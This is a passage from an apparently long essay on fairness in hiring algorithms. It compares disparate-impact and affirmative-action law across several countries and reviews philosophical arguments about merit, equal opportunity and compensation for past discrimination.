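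At the first step, US agencies have long used the four-fifths rule. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, trace it to Californian guidelines of 1972, which federal agencies followed in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies will generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. The calculation is:

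impact ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group

In the running example, hiring by score gives a ratio of 7.5% to 28.3%, or about 0.26, far below 0.8. The 150/50 outcome also fails, with a ratio of 0.5, even though the employer hires qualified people from both groups at the same rate. The 120/80 outcome passes with a ratio of 1. The 100/100 outcome fails in the other direction, because group A's rate is only two-thirds of B's. Any result with 70 to 90 hires from B would pass, so the rule measures distance from demographic parity but allows some departure from it. The rule does not account for qualifications, which the employer can raise in its defence.

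The ratio is a rule of thumb, and it works badly with small numbers. An employer that hires two of ten applicants from one group and one of ten from another has a ratio of 0.5, although the groups differ by only one hire. The ratio is also losing official support. Office of Legal Counsel lawyers concluded in June 2026 that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional, and, according to the National Law Review, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) planned to repeal its interpretive parts of the guidelines from January 2027. Neither step repeals the 1991 statute.

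Other countries borrowed the American idea and changed it. Kirat and colleagues report that British politicians visiting the United States were impressed by *Griggs*, and that Parliament banned indirect discrimination by sex in 1975 and by race in 1976. EU directives now forbid it too, but an employer can justify a rule if it pursues a legitimate aim and the means are necessary and proportionate.

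European claimants can generally start a case more easily than American ones. They do not have to isolate the exact practice that caused the gap, as Americans do, and European judges apply the doctrine to pay and part-time work, which US courts have mostly excluded from it. British claimants do not have to explain the gap either. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants challenged a promotion test that minority candidates passed at about 40% of the white rate, for reasons nobody knew. The UK Supreme Court held that it was enough that the test put the claimants' group at a disadvantage and that they had failed it. That ruling could matter a great deal for applicants rejected by a model that even its owner cannot explain.

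India's Supreme Court recognized indirect discrimination in 2021, in *Nitisha v Union of India*. The army had tested women officers for permanent posts against a fitness standard that men had met when they were younger. But India has no general statute that applies the same principle to private employers. In Brazil, a treaty against racism that took effect with constitutional rank in 2022 covers indirect racial discrimination in public and private life. South Africa's Constitution forbids unfair discrimination, direct or indirect, and presumes that discrimination on a listed ground, such as race or sex, is unfair.

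### No fixed threshold in Europe

EU law does not give engineers a number for how much inequality it permits. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) reviewed rulings of the European Court of Justice and national courts and found that judges rarely set a threshold. The judges usually decide each case on its facts and write that a rule affects "considerably more" or "far more" women than men.

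In *Moreno* the Court found discrimination where 80% of the affected workers were women, and in two other cases on part-time work the figures were about 87% and 88%. An adviser to the Court thought 60% would probably be too low. *Seymour-Smith* concerned a British rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the requirement, and the Court considered the gap too small to show discrimination. The women's rate was 0.89 of the men's, so the rule would also have passed the American four-fifths test. But the Court added that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for a long time.

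Judges do not always need statistics. In *Schnorbus*, the Court of Justice examined a German rule that favoured job applicants who had done military service. Only men had to serve, so the disadvantage to women was obvious. Wachter and colleagues call this approach "contextual equality" and consider it a deliberate strength of EU law. They also warn that although judges can use common sense to identify the effect of a rule about military service, it is a poor guide to a model that combines hundreds of weak clues. A company can also choose whichever fairness measure makes its system look best.

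The case law contains two different comparisons. Let s be the protected group's share of the people an employer selects, and r its share of the people it rejects. The tests for a suspicious result are:

- demographic disparity: r > s
- negative dominance: r > 50% > s

Wachter and colleagues coined the term "negative dominance" for a test that judges already used. It suited the early European cases, which concerned women, because it is equivalent to comparing rates of harm when the protected group is half the population. But it can fail minorities badly. Suppose a company with 100 white employees and 10 Black ones adopts a rule that harms all 10 Black employees. Under negative dominance, the rule is not suspect if it also harms 10 white employees, because Black employees are then not a majority of those harmed. The smaller a group is, the less protection it would get. US courts, whose central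 cases concerned race, more often compared rates.

When the employer in the running example hires by score, group B makes up 15% of those hired and 46% of those rejected. This is clear demographic disparity, but it is not negative dominance because B is not a majority of the rejected.

### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter and colleagues propose that companies and courts use conditional demographic disparity as a common starting point. It repeats the comparison of r and s among people who share some relevant characteristic c, such as a degree or the department they applied to:

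r_c > s_c

In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of men who applied for graduate study and only 35% of women. In the six departments for which public figures exist, women were 32% of the people admitted and 46% of those rejected. Yet most of these departments admitted women at about the same rate as men or a higher one. Women were more likely than men to apply to departments that rejected most applicants. When statisticians averaged the departments' figures, weighted by number of applicants, women were 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected, a slight reversal of the original disparity.

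The same calculation for the 200 jobs shows how much the result depends on the characteristic. The employer hires only qualified people, so B's share of all hires equals its share of qualified hires.

| Outcome (A/B) | B's share of those hired | B's share of everyone rejected | B's share of qualified people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170/30 | 15% | 46% | 35% |
| 150/50 | 25% | 44% | 25% |
| 120/80 | 40% | 40% | 10% |
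| 100/100 | 50% | 38% | 0% |

If a court compares all applicants, the disparity disappears at 120/80, which is demographic parity. If it compares only qualified applicants, the disparity disappears at 150/50, which is equal opportunity. If it compares applicants with the same score, hiring by score shows no disparity, because the employer treated everyone with a given score alike. The choice among these criteria therefore depends on which differences between applicants the court decides are legitimate, not on the measure itself.

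The measure is easiest to abuse through the choice of what to condition on. An employer could condition on attendance at certain schools and make a disparity disappear, although unequal access to those schools may have caused it. Similarly, one might ask why women at Berkeley applied to the departments with the fewest places. Wachter and colleagues leave such questions to judges and say that their measure cannot establish illegality. They advise against searching every possible subgroup, since some will show a gap by chance. They also prefer to report the size of a disparity rather than its statistical significance, because a system that handles millions of people can produce tiny differences that are statistically significant. The calculation also requires data on which groups applicants belong to, which many European employers do not have.

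### Preference forbidden, allowed or required

US courts apply strict scrutiny when a government body classifies people by race. The government must show that it has a compelling interest and needs to use race to serve it. For decades the Supreme Court accepted student diversity as such an interest, within limits. It rejected a quota in 1978 and a points bonus in 2003, but on the same day as the 2003 decision it allowed a law school to consider race as one factor in judging each applicant as a whole. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (Xiang and Raji, 2019) observes that universities responded by being vague about how much race counted. An algorithm with an explicit weight for race would have looked like the forbidden points system.

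The US Supreme Court ended the use of race as a plus factor in university admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which concerned Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The majority held that judges could not measure aims such as training future leaders, that the racial categories were crude, and that favouring some applicants disadvantages others when places are limited. It also objected that the programmes had no end point. Applicants may still write about how race has affected their lives, provided the university judges them as individuals. The ruling applies to private universities that accept federal money, but the majority expressly did not address military academies.

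The case did not decide what employers may do. Under two rulings from 1979 and 1987, an employer may adopt a temporary plan to correct a marked imbalance in jobs long closed to a group. The Court has not overruled them, but their future is doubtful. HR Dive (2026) reports that lawyers expected the Harvard decision to discourage workplace programmes, and that the EEOC withdrew its guidelines on affirmative action in June 2026. The Court held unanimously in *Ames v. Ohio* (2025) that members of a majority group need no extra evidence to bring a discrimination claim. An employer that moved 20 jobs from A to B because of the applicants' race would take a serious legal risk.

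The European Court of Justice worked out its position in three cases about women:

- In *Kalanke* (1995), the city of Bremen automatically preferred an equally qualified woman wherever women held fewer than half the posts. The Court rejected this because the priority was unconditional.
- In *Marschall* (1997), another German state had a similar rule, but a man could still win if reasons specific to him tipped the balance. The Court accepted it.
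- In *Abrahamsson* (2000), a Swedish university appointed a woman as professor over a better-qualified man, under a rule that required only that she be sufficiently qualified. The Court rejected this.

An EU employer may use sex to choose between equally qualified candidates, after assessing each one individually, but not to outweigh a real difference in qualifications. Since the Court's *Kalanke* decision, the EU's treaties have come to permit "specific advantages" for the under-represented sex. A 2022 directive goes further for company boards. It gave large listed companies until 30 June 2026 to fill 40% of non-executive seats, or 33% of all board seats, with the under-represented sex. Companies that fall short must generally choose the candidate of that sex when two candidates are equally qualified.

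Section 159 of the UK's Equality Act 2010 allows a similar tie-break in recruitment and promotion. The employer must reasonably think that the group is disadvantaged or under-represented, the candidates must be equally qualified, the preference must be proportionate, and the employer may not have a policy of always preferring the group. In 2019 an employment tribunal found that Cheshire Police had discriminated against a white heterosexual man after treating 127 applicants who had passed an interview as equal and then preferring some of them for their protected characteristics. The tribunal did not believe that all 127 were equally good. An employer that declared all 400 qualified applicants in the running example equal, and then chose 50 or 80 from B, would face the same objection.

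Section 159 does not extend to Northern Ireland, where the government once went much further. From 2001 to 2011, the police there recruited equal numbers of Catholics and non-Catholics from a pool of qualified applicants. Laws rarely require equal numbers like this, and the policy needed an exemption from EU rules.

India's Constitution expressly permits preferential treatment. Article 15(4) allows the state to make special provisions to advance disadvantaged classes, and Article 16(4) allows it to reserve public posts for classes under-represented in its service. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2020 that these articles permit such measures but do not require them. In *Indra Sawhney* (1992), the court upheld, by six votes to three, the reservation of 27% of central government posts for "other backward classes", on top of existing reservations for listed castes and tribes. It also capped total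 reservations at 50% except in extraordinary situations.

The ceiling has weakened since. A 2019 constitutional amendment added a 10% reservation for poorer people outside the other listed groups. The Supreme Court upheld it by three votes to two in 2022, and the majority reasoned that the ceiling did not apply to this new category. But courts still enforce the ceiling against some states. In 2024, the Patna High Court struck down Bihar's attempt to raise its caste-based reservations to 65%.

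Brazil's Supreme Court unanimously upheld the University of Brasília's racial quota in April 2012. Four months later, Congress passed a law that required every federal university to reserve half its places for state-school students. Within that half, the law set shares for poor applicants and for Black, brown and Indigenous applicants. Congress renewed the system in 2023, lowered the income limit and added quilombolas, members of communities founded by people who had escaped slavery. A 2014 law reserved 20% of federal government jobs for Black and brown candidates, and a 2025 law raised the share to 30% and added Indigenous people and quilombolas.

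Section 9(2) of South Africa's Constitution permits measures to advance people disadvantaged by unfair discrimination. In *Van Heerden* (2004), the Constitutional Court described such measures as part of equality, whereas a US court would treat them as an exception needing special justification. The Employment Equity Act requires larger employers to take such measures. In April 2025, the government published five-year targets for the upper levels of the workforce in 18 sectors. An employer that misses its targets can offer reasons, such as too few vacancies or too few suitable candidates. Opponents of the targets, including the Democratic Alliance party, have argued in court that the targets amount to quotas, which the Act excludes.

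South African judges also allow preferences that go beyond breaking ties between equally qualified candidates. Renate Barnard, a white police officer, scored highest in interviews for a promotion, but the police commissioner left the post empty because appointing her would not have improved racial representation. The Constitutional Court upheld that decision in 2014. Under *Abrahamsson*, an EU employer may not pass over the best candidate to appoint a less qualified one. South Africa's Employment Equity Act also defines suitability for a job broadly, to include people who could learn to do it within a reasonable time.

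### Which groups count

US discrimination law protects people of every race and both sexes. Xiang and Raji point out that computer scientists often equate protected groups with minorities, although white men have brought many of the landmark cases. A test that an engineer designs to detect harm to one group can therefore become evidence for applicants from another. Some other protections cover only one side. The US age discrimination statute that Giannopoulos and colleagues list covers only people aged 40 and over. In Britain, a non-disabled person cannot complain that an employer treated a disabled person better because of the disability.

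EU protection also depends on what the algorithm is used for. The directive on race covers jobs, education, welfare, and goods and services, while the one on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation covers only work. The directives may therefore allow a credit model that disadvantages gay borrowers but prohibit one that has the same effect on an ethnic minority, although many member states go beyond this minimum. Judges also have to decide which traits can stand in for membership of a protected group. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a case about a lender's extra identity checks on borrowers born outside the EU, the Court of Justice held that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin.

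Caste matters a great deal in Indian law but hardly appears in other legal systems. Neither Title VII nor the EU directives mention it. Seattle added it to its anti-discrimination law in 2023, but California's governor vetoed a similar state bill the same year. India restricts the official list of Scheduled Castes, the groups once treated as untouchable, to Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists, so a Christian from one of these castes cannot claim a place reserved for them.

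Inequalities also exist within groups that receive preferential treatment. In *State of Punjab v Davinder Singh* (2024), India's Supreme Court ruled by six to one that states may divide the Scheduled Castes and set aside separate shares for the worst-off among them. Twenty years earlier, it had required states to treat the Scheduled Castes as a single class. In 2025, Telangana used the ruling to split its 15% Scheduled Caste quota among three sets of castes. South Africa's Constitutional Court held in 2016 that a prison service could turn away Coloured applicants, who count as Black under the Employment Equity Act, where their subgroup was already over-represented. But it faulted the service for using only national population figures in the Western Cape, where Coloured people make up a much larger share of the population than they do nationally.

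### Formal and substantive equality

Lawyers often explain these differences with two ideas of equality. Formal equality means treating like cases alike, whatever group a person belongs to. Giannopoulos and colleagues note that some scholars call this the "merit principle". Substantive equality means that the law should also change the social conditions that keep groups unequal, even if this requires treating people differently. American scholars draw a similar contrast between anti-classification, which opposes sorting people by protected traits, and anti-subordination, which opposes hierarchies between groups. Xiang and Raji argue that computer scientists have built anti-classification into their methods, for instance by removing race from the data, but rarely acknowledge anti-subordination as a goal.

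US, EU and Indian law each combine formal and substantive equality. US law has a strongly formal rule on preferential treatment, but under *Griggs* it also considers consequences. EU law permits some preference, but not when candidates' qualifications differ. India's 50% ceiling and its exclusion of better-off members of the "other backward classes" limit a substantive policy for the sake of formal equality.

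History explains part of the pattern. The European Community began as an economic project, and its founding treaty of 1957 required equal pay for men and women, partly because France feared competition from countries that paid women less. EU legislation on race followed only in 2000, which helps to explain why EU case law is richer on sex and part-time work than on race. South Africans wrote their Constitution just after apartheid, when a rule that only ended racial classification would have left white people with most of the land, skills and senior jobs. India's Supreme Court at first took a formal view of equality, and in 1951 it struck down a system in Madras that divided college places among castes and religions. Parliament responded within months by adding Article 15(4) to the Constitution.

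Public opinion is a less reliable guide to a country's laws. Indian spectators in the 60-country experiment were among the least willing to undo the effects of a lottery, yet India has one of the world's largest systems of reservation, or quotas for disadvantaged groups. However, the spectators were judging luck between two strangers, while reservation responds to centuries of exclusion.

Countries with similar histories can also have different laws. Brazil and the United States both enslaved millions of Africans and their descendants. Brazil had no American-style segregation laws after abolition, and for much of the 20th century its leaders described it as a racial democracy, which made quotas look unnecessary. Its judges still approved them unanimously, after years of campaigning by Black movements. American judges disagree about what their country's history requires. The majority in the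 Harvard case read the Fourteenth Amendment of 1868 as a promise of colour-blind law, while Justice Sotomayor noted in dissent that the Congress that proposed it also funded aid for formerly enslaved people. The Amendment's text did not change between 2003, when the Court voted five to four to let universities consider race, and 2023, when six of the nine justices opposed it.

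## What is merit, and why should it decide who is selected?

Under EU law an employer may prefer a woman because of her sex only if she is as well qualified as her rival, so someone has to decide what "well qualified" means. Philosophers have found this hard. The economist Amartya Sen complained that meritocracy, the idea that people should gain positions by merit, "may have many virtues, but clarity is not one of them". People use the word "merit" for what an applicant morally deserves, for how well she would do the job, and for whatever an institution has chosen to reward. An employer that trains a hiring model has to pick one of these meanings, because the model has to be trained to predict something.

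### Effort, ability or a social goal

Suppose two of the 400 qualified applicants for the 200 jobs would sell equally well. One taught herself while working nights, and the other had parents who paid for a course. If merit means moral desert, the self-taught applicant has more of it, and the model should look for signs of past effort, adjusted for where each person started. Few employers have such records. The economist Friedrich Hayek doubted that we want to reward effort. He argued that we want people to be as useful as possible with as little pain and sacrifice, and therefore as little merit of this kind, as possible.

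Most employers take merit to mean ability, but a worker's results also depend on how other people treat them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meritocracy* (2023) gives the example of Daryl, who is faster and more careful than his rival John but would make fewer widgets per hour, because the factory is full of people who dislike his race. Daryl is still the better-qualified applicant, but a model trained on the factory's output would learn to rank people like him lower. Customers can distort sales records in the same way, so predicted sales, the obvious target for a sales job, can also mismeasure ability. Most people would count a saleswoman's friendliness as merit but not her race, even if both raised her sales, and her good looks are harder to classify.

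Sen stressed the choices that institutions make. In "Merit and Justice" (2000), he argued that actions have merit because of the good they do, so defining merit requires some view of what a good society would be like. A society that dislikes large inequalities could count reducing them among the results it rewards. An employer with this aim might train its model to predict sales in districts it had long neglected, which would rank applicants differently. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin once wrote that if a black skin helped a doctor do a particular medical job better, it was "merit" too. He later withdrew the claim, explaining that height may help a player contribute more to a basketball team but is not a virtue. On his later view, an employer can openly pursue and defend a social goal without pretending to measure how good the applicants are.

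### The case for merit

A rule of hiring by merit forbids a manager to hire his nephew for being family or to reject a woman for her sex, because neither kinship nor sex is merit. French revolutionaries wrote such a rule into their Declaration of Rights in 1789, opening public posts to all citizens according to ability. Orchestras apply it when they audition players behind a screen. Mulligan (2018) argues in *Justice and the Meritocratic State* that race and sex have no special moral status in hiring. If history had gone differently, people with bushy eyebrows might have faced the same prejudice, and it would have been wrong for the same reason. His principle is therefore stricter than US discrimination law, which lets private firms hire friends and relatives.

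Another argument for selecting on merit is efficiency, since a society produces more if people do what they are good at. But the most efficient choice for a given post is not always the best-qualified applicant. The philosopher Norman Daniels described two workers, Jack and Jill, who both prefer job A to job B. Suppose Jill would produce 10 units in either job, while Jack would produce 9 in job A and 4 in job B. Jill is better at job A, but giving it to her yields a total of 10 + 4 = 14 units, while giving it to Jack yields 9 + 10 = 19.

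George Sher, another philosopher, argues that selecting by merit shows respect for applicants. An employer that considers only how well people would do the work treats all of them, including those it rejects, as agents whose choices can make a difference. Mulligan illustrates this with Rose, who gives up travel, hobbies and perhaps love to become an excellent philosopher, then loses a post to Billy, who has the right friends and has enjoyed the pleasures she gave up. The argument depends on applicants knowing in advance what selectors will reward. A hiring model that relies on hundreds of clues no applicant could foresee does not meet this condition, even if it predicts sales very well.

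Mulligan and the political philosopher David Miller go further and say that the best applicant deserves the job. They build on Aristotle, who thought that a just distribution keeps rewards in proportion to merit:

reward of X / merit of X = reward of Y / merit of Y

When 100 units are divided among three people in proportion to merit, someone with twice the merit of each of the others gets 50 and they get 25 each. Miller takes merit to mean contribution. He argues that hiring by merit brings people's rewards closest to their contributions, and that a better candidate who loses out can complain that the employer has stopped her from earning what she could have. But he allows that need and equality govern other parts of life. Mulligan thinks justice is entirely a matter of desert. He also claims that people in every culture share this intuition, which is hard to reconcile with the 60-country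 experiment, where merit made almost no difference to Indian and Chinese spectators.

Both versions are hard to apply to hiring. We normally deserve things for what we have done, and an applicant has not yet made the sales that the model predicts. Aristotle's formula also fits jobs badly, because an applicant who narrowly misses the cut-off gets nothing despite deserving almost as much as the last person hired.

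Some philosophers, including Shlomi Segall in *Should the Best Qualified Be Appointed?* (2012), conclude that the best-qualified applicant has no claim to the job. Brian Carey argues in *Justice in Hiring* that employers should often draw lots among all sufficiently qualified applicants, because they have an equal moral claim to meaningful work. In the running example, that means a lottery among 400 people. Mulligan would accept something similar only where applicants are equally good. Even then he would break the tie by desert, and hire the postal worker who spent the summer volunteering in a soup kitchen over the one who spent it on the beach.

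Ned Dobos, in *The Duty to Hire on Merit* (2016), asks to whom an employer owes this duty. If the employer owes it to the candidates, the best candidate can complain whenever the employer hires someone else. If the employer owes it to colleagues, clients or society, she can complain only on their behalf, and they may not mind a lottery among candidates who can all do the work.

### Two kinds of equal opportunity

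Nearly all defenders of merit add that the competition must be open. The American philosopher John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, distinguishes two standards of openness. Under "careers open to talents", everyone has the same legal right to apply for every position. "Fair equality of opportunity" also requires that people with the same talent, and the same willingness to use it, have the same prospects whatever class they were born into. As a formula, for any two classes c and d:

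P(success | talent, willingness, class c) = P(success | talent, willingness, class d)

Suppose talent and willingness are equally common in groups A and B of the running example, but half of A and only a quarter of B are qualified because B's members went to worse schools. An employer that hires strictly by score satisfies the principle of careers open to talents, but the society has already failed to provide fair equality of opportunity, and no employer can fix that alone. Rawls's remedies include schools that even out class barriers and limits on the accumulation of wealth.

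He does not think that fair opportunity is enough either. It would remove the effects of class and leave people's incomes to depend on what he calls the natural lottery, the distribution of inborn talent. So he considers a further rule, the difference principle, under which the better-off may have more only if the arrangement also improves the prospects of the worst-off. Combining the two choices gives four possible societies:

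| | The talented keep what the market pays them | The talented gain only in ways that help the worse-off |
|---|---|---|
| Careers open to talents | Natural liberty | Natural aristocracy |
| Fair equality of opportunity | Liberal equality | Democratic equality |

Rawls prefers democratic equality. He argues that anyone who objects to the influence of class will, on reflection, also object to the influence of inborn talent, since nobody chose either. His principles apply to a society's main institutions, not to individual decisions by employers. A Rawlsian can therefore support hiring by merit, provided the extra output eventually helps the worst off.

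### Does anyone deserve their talents?

Rawls writes that we do not deserve our place in the distribution of talents "any more than we deserve our initial starting place in society". He adds that even the willingness to try hard depends on a happy upbringing. Mulligan sets out the argument that philosophers have usually drawn from these passages, and is careful to say that Rawls may not have intended it. With inborn talent made explicit, it runs:

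1. A person deserves a reward for some quality only if she deserves the quality.
2. She does not deserve a quality that she owes to good fortune, in her genes or her upbringing.
3. People owe all the qualities for which they claim rewards to such good fortune.
4. So nobody deserves any reward.

Rawls accepts that if an institution announces that it will hire the best scorers, the best scorers are entitled to the jobs. But this entitlement comes from the rules, so it can't show that the rules are good. If a race gives blonde runners a ten-second head start, a blonde who wins is entitled to the medal, but most people would still say that a faster brunette deserved it.

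Sher denies that a person must deserve the qualities for which she deserves a reward. If she had to, she would also have to deserve whatever produced those qualities, and so on without end. He thinks the demand can stop at effort, because the capacity for effort is distributed equally enough that less gifted people can succeed by trying. This argument works better for a prize for hard work than for a hiring model, which ranks people by very unequal abilities.

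Robert Nozick gave the best-known reply to Rawls in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), though he conceded much of what Rawls said. Essential Scholars (2023) explains that Nozick agrees that someone born stronger than her neighbour did nothing to deserve it. He argues that she is still entitled to her strength, and to whatever she gains from it without violating rights, because she violated nobody's rights by being born strong.

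Nozick's reply protects talented people from having others treat their talents as common property, but it gives little support to hiring on merit. If holdings are just whenever people acquire them without violating rights, the best applicant's entitlement to her talents gives her no claim to a job. On this view, an employer that owns its jobs may give them to her, to a relative or to members of a race it prefers.

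The premises about good fortune are ambiguous, as Mulligan shows with the example of an apple pie. If "owes to good fortune" means "owes entirely", it is false that people owe all their qualities to fortune, because the baker also decided to bake the pie. If it means "owes partly", any luck at all would cancel a claim, and a baker whose friend had an apple tree would deserve no slice. The sensible reading is that luck weakens a claim in proportion to its share in producing the result. People can then still deserve things, but an employer would need to know how much of each applicant's score came from luck, and no score contains that information. Alan Zaitchik objects more bluntly that an argument must have gone wrong somewhere if it concludes that nobody could ever deserve anything, whatever they did.

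Mulligan's main reply is that genes are not a matter of luck. He borrows Saul Kripke's idea that nobody could have had different biological parents, since a child of other parents would have been someone else. A person who could not have had other genes was not lucky to get the ones she has. On this view, a naturally beautiful winner of a beauty contest deserves her tiara, while one who paid for surgery with an inheritance may not. The argument is ingenious but not very convincing, because a Rawlsian can drop the word "luck" and say that nobody does anything to earn her genes. Mulligan answers that it makes no sense to ask what people did to earn the traits that make them who they are. But we can sensibly say that a child born with a painful genetic disease is worse off through nothing she did.

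Nozick also attacks the difference principle directly. Rawls argues that the less talented could reasonably be asked to cooperate with the more talented on its terms. Nozick imagines the more talented proposing instead that they will cooperate only if they get as much as possible. He asks why Rawls's proposal is fair if this one is outrageous. He then compares what each group gets when everyone cooperates with what it would get if its members cooperated only among themselves. He suspects that the less talented gain more from general cooperation, because they benefit from other people's inventions and skills.

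Rawls answers that the talented already have advantages that nobody had a prior claim to. Nozick thinks this treats goods like manna from heaven, when particular people made them. His point is strong for wages but weaker for a vacancy, because none of the 1,000 applicants created it.

### Can anyone measure merit neutrally?

In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), the political theorist Iris Marion Young accepted for the sake of argument that the best-qualified person should get the job, but denied that employers can usually tell who that is. She argued that a neutral measure of merit would have to separate each worker's technical performance from the evaluators' own values, and that most jobs are too complex for this. People work in teams, so their contributions are hard to separate. Many of them use discretion, and their supervisors often don't know the work well. Employers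 therefore rely on degrees, tests and ratings, which carry assumptions about how a good worker talks and behaves. Groups that already hold the senior posts tend to meet those assumptions. Young concluded that choosing the criteria is a political act and that the people affected should have a say in it.

Her argument applies with full force to hiring models trained on such ratings, since a more accurate model only predicts the raters' opinions better.

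Mulligan replies that such complaints are appeals to merit. In academic hiring, women complain that committees undervalue their work, men complain that committees favour women, and graduates of obscure universities complain that committees prefer famous names. All of them want the committee to judge merit better. Mulligan proposes that selectors use only characteristics that every reasonable person who knows the job considers relevant. He admits that this will leave out some real merits, but thinks that employers have more often erred by counting too many characteristics. Few of the weak clues that a learning program finds in people's data would meet this standard.

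This answers the charge of prejudice but leaves much of Young's case unanswered. Mulligan accepts that reasonable people will weigh the elements of merit differently, and his principle does not specify the weights. Suppose one group of applicants is better at closing sales quickly and another at keeping customers. An employer could give either skill 70% of the weight without breaking Mulligan's rule, and the choice might decide who gets dozens of the 200 jobs.

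### Winners and losers

The British sociologist Michael Young is usually credited with coining the word "meritocracy" in his 1958 satire *The Rise of the Meritocracy*, though three other English academics had used it in print in 1956. None of the four meant it as praise. Rawls, who cites the satire, feared a society in which equality of opportunity means "an equal chance to leave the less fortunate behind".

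The philosopher Michael Sandel has turned this fear into the best-known recent attack on merit. *A Conversation With Michael Sandel*, an account of one of his talks by the Pakistani research institute PIDE, summarizes his argument. Even if chances became more equal, the winners would believe that their success was their own doing and that those who struggled deserved their fate too. The winners become arrogant and the losers demoralized. Unlike most criticisms of meritocracy, this one becomes stronger as the competition becomes fairer, because people who fail have less reason to blame the contest.

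Sandel also objects to the power of elite degrees, but meritocrats have a good answer. Mulligan objects to it just as strongly. He argues that a Harvard education is not much better than one from the University of Massachusetts but pays enormously better, so employers who insist on it are ignoring merit. He adds that a real meritocracy would have almost no inherited wealth and would tax away income that people did not earn by contributing, so losing out would harm people less than it does now.

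Mulligan has less to offer on attitudes. He makes personal responsibility the ethos of his ideal society and says that a person is "wholly responsible for the course of his life" only there, which is close to the belief that Sandel thinks causes the harm. It also fits badly with Mulligan's view that genes partly determine merit, because an applicant who loses for lack of natural ability did not choose to have less of it. A more modest meritocrat could tell the 800 rejected applicants only that others were likely to sell more. That would be kinder and more accurate, but it gives up the claim that the winners deserved to win.

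### Confucian meritocracy

The Chinese thinkers Confucius, Mencius and Xunzi made a different case for merit in government, hardly mentioning what candidates deserve. They held that rulers exist to promote the well-being and virtue of the people, so power should go to the virtuous and able instead of the nobly born. Mencius thought inequality natural, and argued that nobody would make fine shoes if rough ones sold for the same price. The imperial examinations later put part of this ideal into practice. On this view, the state should select the best official because the people will live better under her, so picking someone worse wrongs the people more than it wrongs the rejected candidate. Merit here includes character, which is much harder for an examination or a model to measure than knowledge.

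Several contemporary philosophers have revived the idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Bell proposes "democracy at the bottom, experimentation in the middle, and meritocracy at the top", with examinations helping to promote the ablest officials. Joseph Chan would keep an elected chamber and add a second one of experienced public servants. Tongdong Bai defends human rights and the rule of law on Confucian grounds, but thinks a government earns its authority by serving the people. He says democracies do this badly because voters know too little. These writers often point to China's stability and growth, but they are not apologists for its ruling party. Their theories lend little support to ranking applicants for sales jobs, since the tradition does not require ordinary jobs or incomes to follow merit, and Bell rejects the view that they should.

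Some critics of Confucian political meritocracy are themselves Confucians. One group argues that people develop virtues such as humaneness and righteousness partly by taking part in politics, so a state that leaves decisions to the able limits everyone else's moral development. Sungmoon Kim argues that democracy copes better with citizens who disagree deeply about morals and money. Elena Ziliotti argues that democracy better promotes the people's well-being and is therefore more faithful to Confucius.

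Western defenders of democracy have a mathematical argument for a similar conclusion. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows that if voters choose independently between two options, and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group. If each voter is right 55% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 84% of the time, more often than a single expert who is right 80% of the time. Meritocrats reply that real voters copy one another, so their errors do not cancel out. But officials who have all passed the same examination may also make the same errors.

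## When is it fair to prefer members of a disadvantaged group?

An employer that moves 20 of its 200 jobs from group A to group B owes a reason to the 20 people from A who lose out. The Blog of the APA's *Teaching Affirmative Action* (2018) distinguishes three common reasons: making up for past discrimination, countering present unfairness and achieving diversity. A person can accept any of these and reject the others. Some philosophers add a fourth reason, integrating groups that live and work apart so that one is no longer subordinate to another. The four reasons justify preferring different people, to different degrees and for different lengths of time.

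| Argument | Who should benefit | How much | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | People whom past wrongs harmed | Enough to make up their loss | Their loss is made good |
| Correcting a biased measure | Applicants whom the measure underrates | The size of the error | The measure is accurate |
| Integration | Capable members of segregated or subordinated groups | Enough to get beyond token numbers | The segregation or subordination ends |
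| Diversity | Anyone whose background adds something | As much as the institution gains from it | No fixed end |

### Compensation for past wrongs

In 1973 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson defended job preferences for women and Black Americans as redress for their long exclusion from universities and workplaces. The argument's premises are that a community owes something to people it has wronged, that they are still worse off because of it, and that a job is a suitable way to make amends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Affirmative Action*, several philosophers raised the main objection within a few years. They argued that the preferences help well-educated women and Black applicants, whom past wrongs probably harmed least, at the expense of young white men, who are least likely to have committed those wrongs.

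Compensation also requires a measure of the harm. Elizabeth Anderson's *Integration, Affirmative Action, and Strict Scrutiny* (2002) describes a US court that required the University of Maryland to prove that it had discriminated, that the effects persisted, how much damage its own actions had done, and that its programme helped only the people it had harmed, and only to the extent it had harmed them. Anderson thinks hardly any university could prove all this, because nobody can separate the effects of one institution's discrimination from those of housing, schools and other employers. If the employer in the running example could trace only five of the 20 jobs to its own past conduct, strict compensation would justify moving only five.

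Anderson sets out one reply in defence of group remedies, although her own case does not depend on it. Suppose discrimination has harmed 95 of every 100 members of a group, but only 10 could prove it in court. Compensating the whole group would give five people something they are not owed, while requiring individual proof would leave 85 harmed people with nothing. The reply is persuasive where harm is that widespread, but it does not justify giving the compensation to the group's best-qualified members.

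Mary Anne Warren and James Rachels responded to the complaints of rejected white or male applicants by arguing that these applicants mostly lose an advantage they never earned, since they did not face the obstacles their competitors faced. This may be true on average, but an employer rejects individuals, and some of them had no such advantage. Anderson sees no general injustice in having people share the burden of correcting a social wrong, whether or not they gained from it, just as people who have never committed a crime still pay taxes for the police.

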